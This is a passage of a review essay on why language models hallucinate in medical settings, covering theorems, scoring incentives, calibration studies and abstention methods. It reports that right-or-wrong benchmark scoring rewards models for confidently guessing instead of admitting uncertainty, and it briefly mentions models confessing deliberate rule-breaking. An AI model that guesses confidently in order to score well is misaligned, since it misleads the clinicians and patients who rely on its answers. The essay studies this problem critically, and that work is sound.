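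| An interaction between clarithromycin and a new drug, when clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that breaks the new drug down | Perhaps never, but the pharmacology is there | No, because the model can infer it |
| The age, job and timing of symptoms in a single case report | Once | Yes |
| The allergies of the patient in the room | Never | Not strictly, but without the record the model can only guess |

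The line between facts the proof covers and facts it does not is not sharp. The adult dose of a common antibiotic appears in many texts, but the dose for a premature baby with kidney failure may appear in only a few. Drug interactions vary in how well pharmacology predicts them, so "inferable" is a matter of degree. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to err on systematic facts, and they note that people often class such mistakes as reasoning errors instead of hallucinations.

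A patient's private record is outside the source of the training text. A model that invents an allergy for that patient is wrong because it never had the information, which is a simpler reason than the one in the proof. The model can abstain, or someone can give it the record, which makes the task closed-domain.

That leaves the case report as the only example to which the theorem clearly applies. Doctors sometimes need such details, such as when looking for precedents for a strange drug reaction. But most clinical questions concern doses, diagnoses and guidelines, which many texts repeat. The theorem therefore seems to apply directly to only a small part of medical question answering.

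The closest published evidence is on how errors vary with how common a fact is. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) tested models on single-step medical facts and attributes the worst results mainly to rare terms. Accuracy on signs and symptoms was 41%, and the difficult terms included "swallow syncope" (fainting on swallowing) and "asterixis". *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the patient's features. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* recommends training on more text about rare diseases.

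But rare facts are not necessarily singletons. Asterixis, a flapping tremor of the hands, is a textbook sign of liver failure, so a large training corpus must mention it many times. It must also mention most named rare diseases more than once. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on such facts, so these results suggest that models memorise or use uncommon facts badly, and that better models could make fewer of these errors.

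Other evidence shows almost no link with frequency. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined invented codes for SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each clinical concept a number, and estimated how common each concept is from 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of invented codes was −0.04, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. This is weak evidence against sorting by frequency, however, because doctors write the names of diseases rather than their codes, so a disease may be common in discharge summaries while its code is rare in the training text. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025) describes rare biomedical knowledge as largely unexplored, unlike general questions, where research shows that accuracy rises with the popularity of the subject.

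### Why falsehoods survive post-training

If post-trained models can abstain, we need another explanation for why they still state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing scores higher whenever there is any chance of being right. Developers use these scores to choose their data, their training methods and the models they release, which favours models that guess.

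They illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, with 21.8% of questions right against 20.2%. Its accuracy rose by six percentage points, but it answered 62 more questions in every hundred, and nearly all of the extra answers were wrong.

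The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table works this out for three targets.

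| Target, t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if p = 0.6 | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The September 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for a wrong answer at a confidence threshold of t = 0.75 as 2. The *Nature* article gives the correct value, 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The article also describes an equivalent rule that is easier to explain, in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing.

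Several national exams already penalize wrong answers, including NEET, the entrance exam for Indian medical schools. The new proposal is to state the penalty in the questions of benchmarks that developers already care about, instead of in separate tests for hallucination. The right penalty depends on the harm an error would do, which varies by use, so developers would be unlikely to agree on an unstated one. Kalai and colleagues argue that if the penalty is stated, a single model could be the best at every penalty level.

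Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards, covering science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning, to see how common right-or-wrong scoring is. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Even there, Kalai and colleagues think an honest "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with some hallucinations would get a 5 or 6. None of the ten is specifically a medical benchmark. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four older tests, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

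### Objections to the scoring account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the account altogether. They argue that a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, only continues patterns in text and has no representation of what it knows, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. They instead propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks any it cannot confirm.

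They are wrong that a transformer cannot withhold an answer because it must always produce more text. "I don't know" is also text, and GPT-5-mini produced something like it for most of the SimpleQA questions. They also write as if OpenAI attributed hallucination purely to incentives, although half of Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns pretraining. But they are right that rewarding a model for abstaining does not give it the knowledge of when to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a similar scoring rule, makes this point about its own method. An external checker is a reasonable response, but, much like the system with a database and a calculator, it can confirm only what its store contains.

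In practice, models often ignore a stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a target of t = 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models' ignorance of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because they barely responded to the target even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

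Larger models do somewhat better. Kalai and colleagues tried stated penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in all cases but one a higher penalty led to more abstention. Still, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to penalties. They tested 11 models that were leading at the time on questions from three benchmarks, including the medical exam questions of MedQA, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even at 100 points, where an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 99% likely to be right.

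The same study suggests that penalties for wrong answers work when developers build them into training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a set penalty for a wrong answer. On hard mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. They found a similar trade-off on medical questions, including those in MedQA, which they had not used in training. This supports the view that rewards affect how often models guess, and it is evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that rewards can't teach a model when to abstain.

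Mohamadi and colleagues found less support for using one model for every target. When they trained a single model on varying penalties and stated the penalty in the prompt, the model responded only weakly to it and did not match the models trained for one penalty each. Penalties can also be too high. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained from everything. New leaderboards might therefore reduce hallucination mostly by persuading developers to change their training, and less by changing how existing models respond to instructions.

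Human feedback may also encourage hallucination during post-training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the scoring explanation alongside one in which raters prefer replies that agree with them and so teach models to agree. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis in a question could then get a false confirmation, regardless of how benchmarks treat "I don't know". Three of the four researchers who proposed the scoring explanation have worked for OpenAI, which chooses the rewards for its own models, so their heavy emphasis on shared benchmarks calls for some caution.

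Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence target, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining is crude. The second limitation matters a great deal in medicine, because a tenfold error in a methotrexate dose and a wrong publication year for a guideline would carry the same penalty.

### Penalties in medical tests

Some medical studies have begun to deduct points for a model's wrong answers. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, scored four open models under the rules of the exam that Spanish doctors sit for specialist training. A right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank earns nothing. The penalty is a third of the reward, so t = 0.25. On 1,552 questions, even the models' least confident answers were right more than a quarter of the time, so abstaining never raised their scores.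 The researchers knew of no earlier study that had scored a model under this exam's penalty.

The Spanish penalty cancels the benefit of random guessing among four options, but it does not reflect the harm a wrong answer could do to a patient. A model could follow the rule perfectly and still give answers that are 70% likely to be wrong. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) instead adds an option to abstain to questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a medical question bank. It reports accuracy and abstention separately, which leaves readers to decide how heavily to penalize an error.

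Outside medicine, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which implies a target of 80%, for systems that answer from retrieved documents. The systems are not told the penalty, so the scores reflect how often they abstain by default. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis. Relative to the reward for a right answer, that is 300 times the penalty in the Spanish exam.

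## Other proofs that language models must err

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound disappears if a model is badly enough calibrated, but Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid falsehoods if the model still makes new statements. Other researchers have concluded that language models must err, but from very different assumptions about what programs can compute, how much a model can remember or how much of a language it must cover. Few of their proofs show how often the errors occur.

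### Innovation

Das and Srivastava keep Kalai and Vempala's setting and define innovation as the probability that the model generates a statement outside its training data. This is g(U) in the earlier notation. A developer can measure it by generating statements and searching for them in the training data, but a hospital usually can't, because companies rarely release the training data for commercial models.

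Every hallucination is an innovation, since the training data contain no falsehoods. To prove that innovation also implies hallucination, Das and Srivastava assume that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. If the source contains at most K facts, each of the |U| unseen statements has a probability of at most K/|U| of being one. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

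g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

Suppose a model trained on the rare case reports generates a new report 5% of the time, and there are a million falsehoods for every fact. With 99% certainty, at least 99.99% of its new reports are false, so its hallucination rate is almost exactly 5%.

The bound has no calibration term. Miscalibration reduces falsehoods only if it moves probability from unseen statements to ones in the training data. The case-report model had to be miscalibrated by at least 0.19 to avoid falsehoods, but a model could also be that miscalibrated because it invents too many reports.

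The error rate doesn't depend directly on the size of the training set either. More data helps if the model then makes fewer new statements. But under these assumptions, a model that makes new statements 5% of the time is wrong about 5% of the time, whether it learned from a thousand reports or a billion.

Das and Srivastava's weaker version of Kalai and Vempala's bound replaces the missing mass p(U) with p(U)/(K + 1), then subtracts the miscalibration and a small correction. They interpret it as showing that the missing mass controls the hallucination rate, but the bound is very loose. In the case-report example, the 200,000 singletons alone make K at least 200,000, so the main term is at most about one in a million. Subtracting a miscalibration of 0.02 would make the bound negative and therefore useless.

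They trained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. A person and four language models then judged whether each new text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely followed the innovation rate. However, the judges assessed whether a text made sense, not whether it was true, so the result is weak evidence about fluent falsehoods.

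### New statements that a model can infer

In much of medicine, unseen statements are not equally likely to be true. For example, pharmacology might make the unrecorded interaction between clarithromycin and a new drug 90% likely. Das and Srivastava allow for such differences with Kalai and Vempala's factor r, which caps how many times likelier than average any unseen statement can be. The bound becomes

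g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − rK/(δ|U|))

If the average chance is one in a million, r must be at least 900,000 to cover the interaction, and the bound then holds with less than 10% confidence. A single statement of this kind is enough to lower the confidence this far, even if the model never generates it.

The proof suggests a more useful calculation. The expected share of a model's new statements that are false is one minus their average chance of being true, weighted by how often the model generates each. If a model makes 1,000 new statements, of which 900 are drug interactions that are each 90% likely and 100 are invented case reports, we should expect about 190 to be false. The original bound would give nearly 1,000. New statements about arbitrary facts are therefore nearly all false, but the share falls to the extent that a model can infer new facts and generates the likely ones.

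The framework's definition of a fact is also a problem for medicine, because it counts a correct inference that nobody has written down as a hallucination, along with almost every sentence in a new patient's note. Das and Srivastava suggest treating retrieved documents as part of the training data, and a transcript could be treated the same way. "No fever" would then count as innovation if nobody mentioned fever, while a "three-week cough" recorded in the transcript would not. But this makes innovation little more than another name for closed-domain hallucination, and the theorem doesn't show that an AI scribe must innovate at all.

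### Limits on what programs can compute

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a program that returns an answer to every input. They define the truth as a function f that gives the one correct answer to each input, and a model hallucinates if its answer to at least one input differs from f's.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Take any collection of models that a program can list, and call them h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, with a separate entry for each stage of training. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Choose f so that its answer to s₀ differs from h₀'s, its answer to s₁ differs from both h₀'s and h₁'s, and so on. Model h₅, for example, is then wrong on s₅ and every later input, and every model in the list is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

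This proves that there is some truth the models must get wrong, but not that they must get medical truth wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. But the same proof applies to a dose calculator that has never given a wrong dose, because there is always some function that the calculator does not compute. They also conclude that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids or human control. This may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover models that draw on external knowledge, and Xu and colleagues call it "inapplicable" to them.

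*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and no program can solve it in every case. The paper argues that every stage, from compiling the training data to generating text, has a "non-zero probability" of producing hallucinations, and that fact-checking cannot eliminate them. But an AI scribe doesn't have to solve the halting problem to write clinical notes, and a non-zero probability could be as low as one in a trillion.

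Mohsin and colleagues infer from infinitely many failures that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, explain why this doesn't follow. They accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every possible model fails. But an infinite set of inputs can still have a tiny probability. Suppose that half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that fails on exactly the questions longer than 20 words fails on infinitely many possible questions, but on fewer than one in a million of those that people ask.

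Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the correct answers are, some training procedure can make the probability of error as small as we like, given enough correct examples drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. The procedure memorises the answers to short questions. For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They acknowledge that this amount of data is enormous and offer the memoriser only as a device for the proof. Their result shows that diagonalisation cannot explain frequent errors, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a reliable clinical model this way.

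It also does not conflict with Kalai and Vempala's theorem. The memoriser succeeds because its vast training set leaves almost no missing mass. Suzuki and colleagues mistakenly describe the theorem as covering cases where the training distribution differs from the real one, but Kalai and Vempala draw the training data from the true source.

Allowing a model to abstain changes the computability argument but doesn't remove it. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers programs that may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain". In a formal theory rich enough for Gödel's theorem, no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. If such a program never errs, it must therefore abstain on some provable or refutable statements. Simpler theories, such as arithmetic with only addition, don't have this limit,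 and checking whether a dose exceeds a maximum is simpler still. Imamura notes that the result is a worst-case one and that it does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

### Breadth and validity

A model can also avoid errors by saying very little. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this with a game between an adversary and a generator. The adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a possibly infinite list of candidates. It then reveals the valid strings one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a valid string that the adversary hasn't revealed, and it is never told whether it succeeded.

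Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a generator can always reach a point after which it makes no more errors. Their generator does this by restricting what it produces. Suppose the language is either all whole numbers or only the even ones, and every number so far has been even. Producing only even numbers is safe, but it may miss half the language. With two candidates, the generator can produce even numbers until an odd one appears in the input. With infinitely many, it may never determine which candidate is correct, and it may produce strings from an ever narrower part of the language.

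Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most collections of candidate languages, no generator in a broad class that includes next-word predictors can both avoid errors and cover every unseen valid string. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) shows the same conflict under the other proposed formal definitions of breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears for any list of languages if the generator also receives examples of invalid strings. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such examples.

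Covering every valid string is a strict requirement. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that a generator can stop making errors and still cover a positive fraction of the language. According to Kleinberg and Wei's *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), that fraction can always be a half, and no generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can claim about half of the strings first. Good overall coverage can still leave large gaps, much as a medical model might write accurately about common diseases but never mention a whole family of rare ones. When Kleinberg and Wei require good coverage in every large region of the language, the best possible guarantee falls to zero for some collections of languages.

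Such gaps could harm patients who rely on a model for medical answers. They matter much less for an AI scribe, which has to write one correct note about one patient and doesn't need to be able to write every possible note.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow errors to continue forever and limit only their long-run rate. A generator that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on never stops making errors, but it makes only 20 in its first million steps, and its error rate tends to zero. They prove that for every error rate above zero, up to 100%, some collection of languages has no generator that can guarantee a lower rate. These collections are too large to fit even in an infinite list. The languages that programs can recognise all fit in such a list, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result covers them and a generator can eventually stop making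 errors.

Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that repetition can make an error rate misleading. If a model generates the same true sentence 99 times and one false sentence once, its error rate is only 1%, even though half of its distinct sentences are false.

### Limited memory

Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't explain invented citations, but they suggested limited capacity as a reason. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) gives a precise version of this explanation. Its model is trained on every fact, with no errors in the data, and may reject anything it wasn't trained on. But the facts have no pattern, falsehoods vastly outnumber them, and the model has limited memory.

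The model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. Guo and Li prove that the memory it needs per fact depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its confidence distributions for facts and for falsehoods, which measures how much the two differ. A model that accepts every fact and a share ε of the falsehoods needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. The table gives the results for a world with a million falsehoods per fact.

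| Share of falsehoods accepted, ε | Memory per fact | Falsehoods accepted per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 bits | 0.001 |

Even at one in a million, a model that generated statements evenly from everything it accepted would be wrong half the time.

If training minimises cross-entropy, the best use of limited memory is to give every fact, and some falsehoods, the same high confidence rather than to forget some facts. Raising the confidence threshold for an answer then cannot separate the facts from those falsehoods. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs).

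Memory limits are a plausible explanation for why models invent citations and SNOMED CT codes, since the real ones have to be memorised. They are a weaker explanation for errors about drug interactions that follow from pharmacology. Guo and Li also note that memory stops being the limiting factor when a model can consult an external source. Their formula can't yet predict an error rate for a real model, because the memory available for one kind of fact may be far smaller than one would estimate from the model's total size.

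### Possible errors and frequent errors

"Language models must hallucinate" can mean that errors have a non-zero probability or that they are frequent. A hospital whose AI scribe drafts 500,000 notes a year would expect one note with a hallucination every two million years if the rate were one in a trillion, but 25,000 such notes every year if it were one in twenty. The scribe "must hallucinate" in the first sense at either rate, so estimating the risk to patients requires knowing how frequent the errors are.

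The computability proofs show only that errors exist for truths constructed to make the models fail. The results on breadth describe behavior in the limit and don't give an error rate for any real model. Kalai and Vempala, Das and Srivastava, and Guo and Li do give rates, but each calculation requires information that hospitals don't have: the singleton rate and miscalibration, the innovation rate, or the memory available for a given kind of fact. These rates also apply mainly to arbitrary facts recalled from training, so a hospital can't use them to work out how many of its scribe's notes are wrong. It has to have a sample of the notes checked against what was said.

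## Experiments on calibration and on whether models know when they are wrong

Hospitals cannot measure the singleton rate in a commercial model's training data, but researchers who create their own training data can set it. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used such data to test two predictions of Kalai and Vempala's lower bound, that hallucination rises with the singleton rate and that miscalibration can reduce hallucination.

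### Tests with synthetic facts

The simplest experiments by Miao and Kearns used bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. Each fact was a list of six items from a film database: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They gave each fact a random number of copies from a Pareto distribution, so a few facts had very many copies and most had few. Changing the shape of this distribution changed the singleton rate. They drew 10,000 training examples from the pool of copies and had the trained model generate 10,000 lists. Any list that did not match a real entry counted as a hallucination.

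Hallucinations rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% of the output when no fact was a singleton to about 50% when every fact was. A perfectly calibrated model would have hallucinated nearly all the time when every fact was a singleton. These models hallucinated less because their miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a model trained on 10,000 singletons that hallucinates 50% of the time must have a miscalibration of at least about 0.44. The exact slope varied with the model and the data, so Miao and Kearns use the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

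They then counted some training examples twice to change the miscalibration while keeping the original sample, and so its singleton rate, the same. Repeating 312 of the 5,000 examples, about 6%, raised miscalibration and in some cases halved hallucination. The repeated examples drew probability away from uncertain combinations of items, many of which were false. Repeating all 5,000 had no effect, because it left their proportions unchanged.

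The effect was weaker and less consistent in transformers. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. For T5-Small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, although it would have improved slightly without the repetition. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. The GPT-2 results are probably the better guide to clinical models, since most current chatbots share its basic design.

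These experiments support the direction of the effect the theory predicts, but they don't isolate its cause. A bigram model chooses a film's year from the film's genre alone, so some of its errors come from the poor model rather than from rare facts. Samples with fewer singletons also tend to contain fewer distinct facts, which by itself makes them easier to learn.

The synthetic data also lack most of the difficulties of medical text. The training examples were all true and the researchers had a complete list of the facts, whereas real medical text contains mistakes, outdated advice and facts that a model can infer from others. The experiments can't show how many medical facts appear exactly once in a real training corpus, or how post-training changes the result. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may generate the facts repeated in training too often. A medical model could then suggest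 a few frequently repeated diagnoses to patients who do not have those conditions.

### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that pretraining produces calibrated models is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. GPT-4's confidence in its answers closely matched how often they were right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards. The charts cover only multiple-choice questions, so they are indirect evidence about the generated statements in Kalai and Vempala's theorem.

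In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models newer than GPT-4 on 2,000 medical multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. They then grouped the answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model would score zero on a large enough test.

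| Model | Mean calibration error across specialties |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |

Accurate models were not always well calibrated. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate of the six but came fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. The average calibration error also varied by specialty, from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this error is due to chance, because with only 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that got 90% right would still typically have an error of 0.02 or more.

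A model that is always right but always reports 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.10. Boie and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that an error of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. Their results also can't show how post-training affects calibration, because they tested no base models.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from the probability it gives its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in nine models, using 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-3.5 typically reported a confidence of 100 out of 100 but got about 60% of the questions right. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.70, which ranges from near chance to mediocre. The probability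 a model gave to the answer letter it chose did better in every model, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87.

A doctor using a chatbot normally sees only the worse of these two signals. Reading the probabilities requires a developer's programming interface, and Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not provide probabilities at the time. The probability of a single letter also doesn't help when the answer is free text.

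### The cost of abstaining

For a model to abstain on the right questions, its confidence must discriminate well between its correct and incorrect answers. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. The highest value they cite for GPT-4 on medical questions is 0.79, for diagnosis. The best result for choosing a treatment was 0.71.

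To show what such values mean in practice, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with well-calibrated confidence scores and an AUROC of 0.71. The simulated model abstained when its confidence fell below a cutoff. Reducing errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

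The appendix to their paper shows that the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model does not answer. The table applies their results to 1,000 medical questions.

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstaining | 750 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| AUROC 0.71 | 360 | 50 | 390 | 200 | 12% |
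| AUROC 0.85 | 540 | 50 | 210 | 200 | 8% |

A doctor who reads an answer cares about the last column. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model declines to answer 590 of the 1,000 questions, and about one in eight of its remaining answers is still wrong. We can calculate from the confidence distributions in the appendix that the model would have to decline about 979 questions for only 5% of its answers to be wrong. That would leave roughly 20 right answers and one wrong one.

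That last result depends heavily on how many wrong answers have very high confidence in the simulation, and real models can do much better. In Bentegeac and colleagues' study, GPT-4o got 89% of the exam questions right. Applying the researchers' preferred cutoff to the probability of its chosen letter kept 79% of the right answers and only 13% of the wrong ones. Per 1,000 questions, that would give about 703 right answers and 14 wrong ones, an error rate of 2% among the answers given, while withholding 187 right answers. GPT-4o started with fewer errors than the simulated model, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.87). But the researchers chose the cutoff using the same questions on which they measured its performance, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

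Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never be able to separate all their right answers from their wrong ones. As evidence, they cite classifiers that read truthfulness from a model's internal state but work poorly on new kinds of question. They also cite research in which models learned to confess to deliberate rule-breaking, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. Other researchers argue that models do represent the truth internally and that better methods could extract it. The published AUROC values can't settle this because they measure only how well existing methods work.

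### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when researchers ask it the same question many times. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested it on 706 questions about medical images. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each question 15 times, with a setting that makes answers more varied. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and put two in the same group if each implied the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

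semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ

If all 15 answers agree, the entropy is 0. If all 15 differ, it is about 1.18. Wienholt and colleagues rejected questions with an entropy above 0.6 or, in a stricter test, above 0.3. Even the stricter cutoff allows considerable disagreement. If a model answers "pneumonia" nine times and "pulmonary oedema" six times, the entropy is 0.29, so the question still passes the stricter test.

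With the stricter cutoff, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but it answered only 334 of the 706 questions. It withheld about 110 of its 365 right answers, and nearly a quarter of the answers it gave were still wrong. GPT-4.1's accuracy improved less. The paper reports a rise from 54.8% to 63.8%, but the second figure seems to be a misprint, because the model's results for the two sets of images combine to 68.3%.

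Much of GPT-4o's improvement came from answering easier questions. On one set of images, the filter kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan, which radiologists rarely need a model to identify, but only 11 of 125 about what was abnormal. GPT-4o got four of those 11 right. The filter was right to reject most questions about abnormalities, but it was least useful for these questions, which matter most to a diagnosis.

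Semantic entropy also can't detect an error that a model repeats consistently. In one case, GPT-4o wrongly answered "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports a similar problem with harder clinical questions. Agreement between repeated answers made o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models look more confident than their low accuracy justified. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) responds to this weakness by combining semantic entropy with the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct.

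Results are better when questions have a fixed list of answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 clinical questions with four options each. They let the models answer in free text and grouped the replies by the option chosen, which avoids having to judge whether two diagnoses mean the same thing. On the more common specialties, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.86 for s1.1-32B, two models that write out their reasoning. The average probability of the words in a reply had an AUROC of only 0.66 and 0.74 for the same two models.

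The appendix to *Mind the Gap* repeats the test with more varied answers and reports an AUROC of 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. This is above the range Yona and colleagues found, though the result may not carry over to questions without answer options. Llama-3.2-3B got 42% of the questions right but had an AUROC of 0.87, so a model that does poorly on medical questions can still give a useful signal of when it is wrong.

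Asking every question ten or fifteen times is slow and takes a lot of compute. Testoni and Calixto also tried a method that needs only one reply. It uses the length of the model's written reasoning, the number of questions in it and the number of times the word "Wait" appears. These three measures gave an AUROC of 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for s1.1-32B.

### Conformal prediction

A model that is unsure between two answers could give both. Conformal prediction does this systematically, returning a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It requires a calibration set, a sample of questions with known answers that the model did not see in training.

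Suppose we have 99 such questions and put each one to a model 20 times. Each question's score is the share of replies that did not give the right answer, so a question with 14 right replies out of 20 scores 0.3. We sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest, say 0.7, as the cutoff. For a new question, the set then includes every answer that appears in at least 30% of the replies. If 12 of the 20 replies are "amoxicillin", 7 are "doxycycline" and 1 is "tetracycline", the set contains amoxicillin and doxycycline.

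If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cutoff, in which case the set contains the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated, although a poor model will need larger sets.

Testoni and Calixto tried conformal prediction on three models with 70 billion parameters, aiming for 90%.

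| Model | Sets containing the right answer | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|
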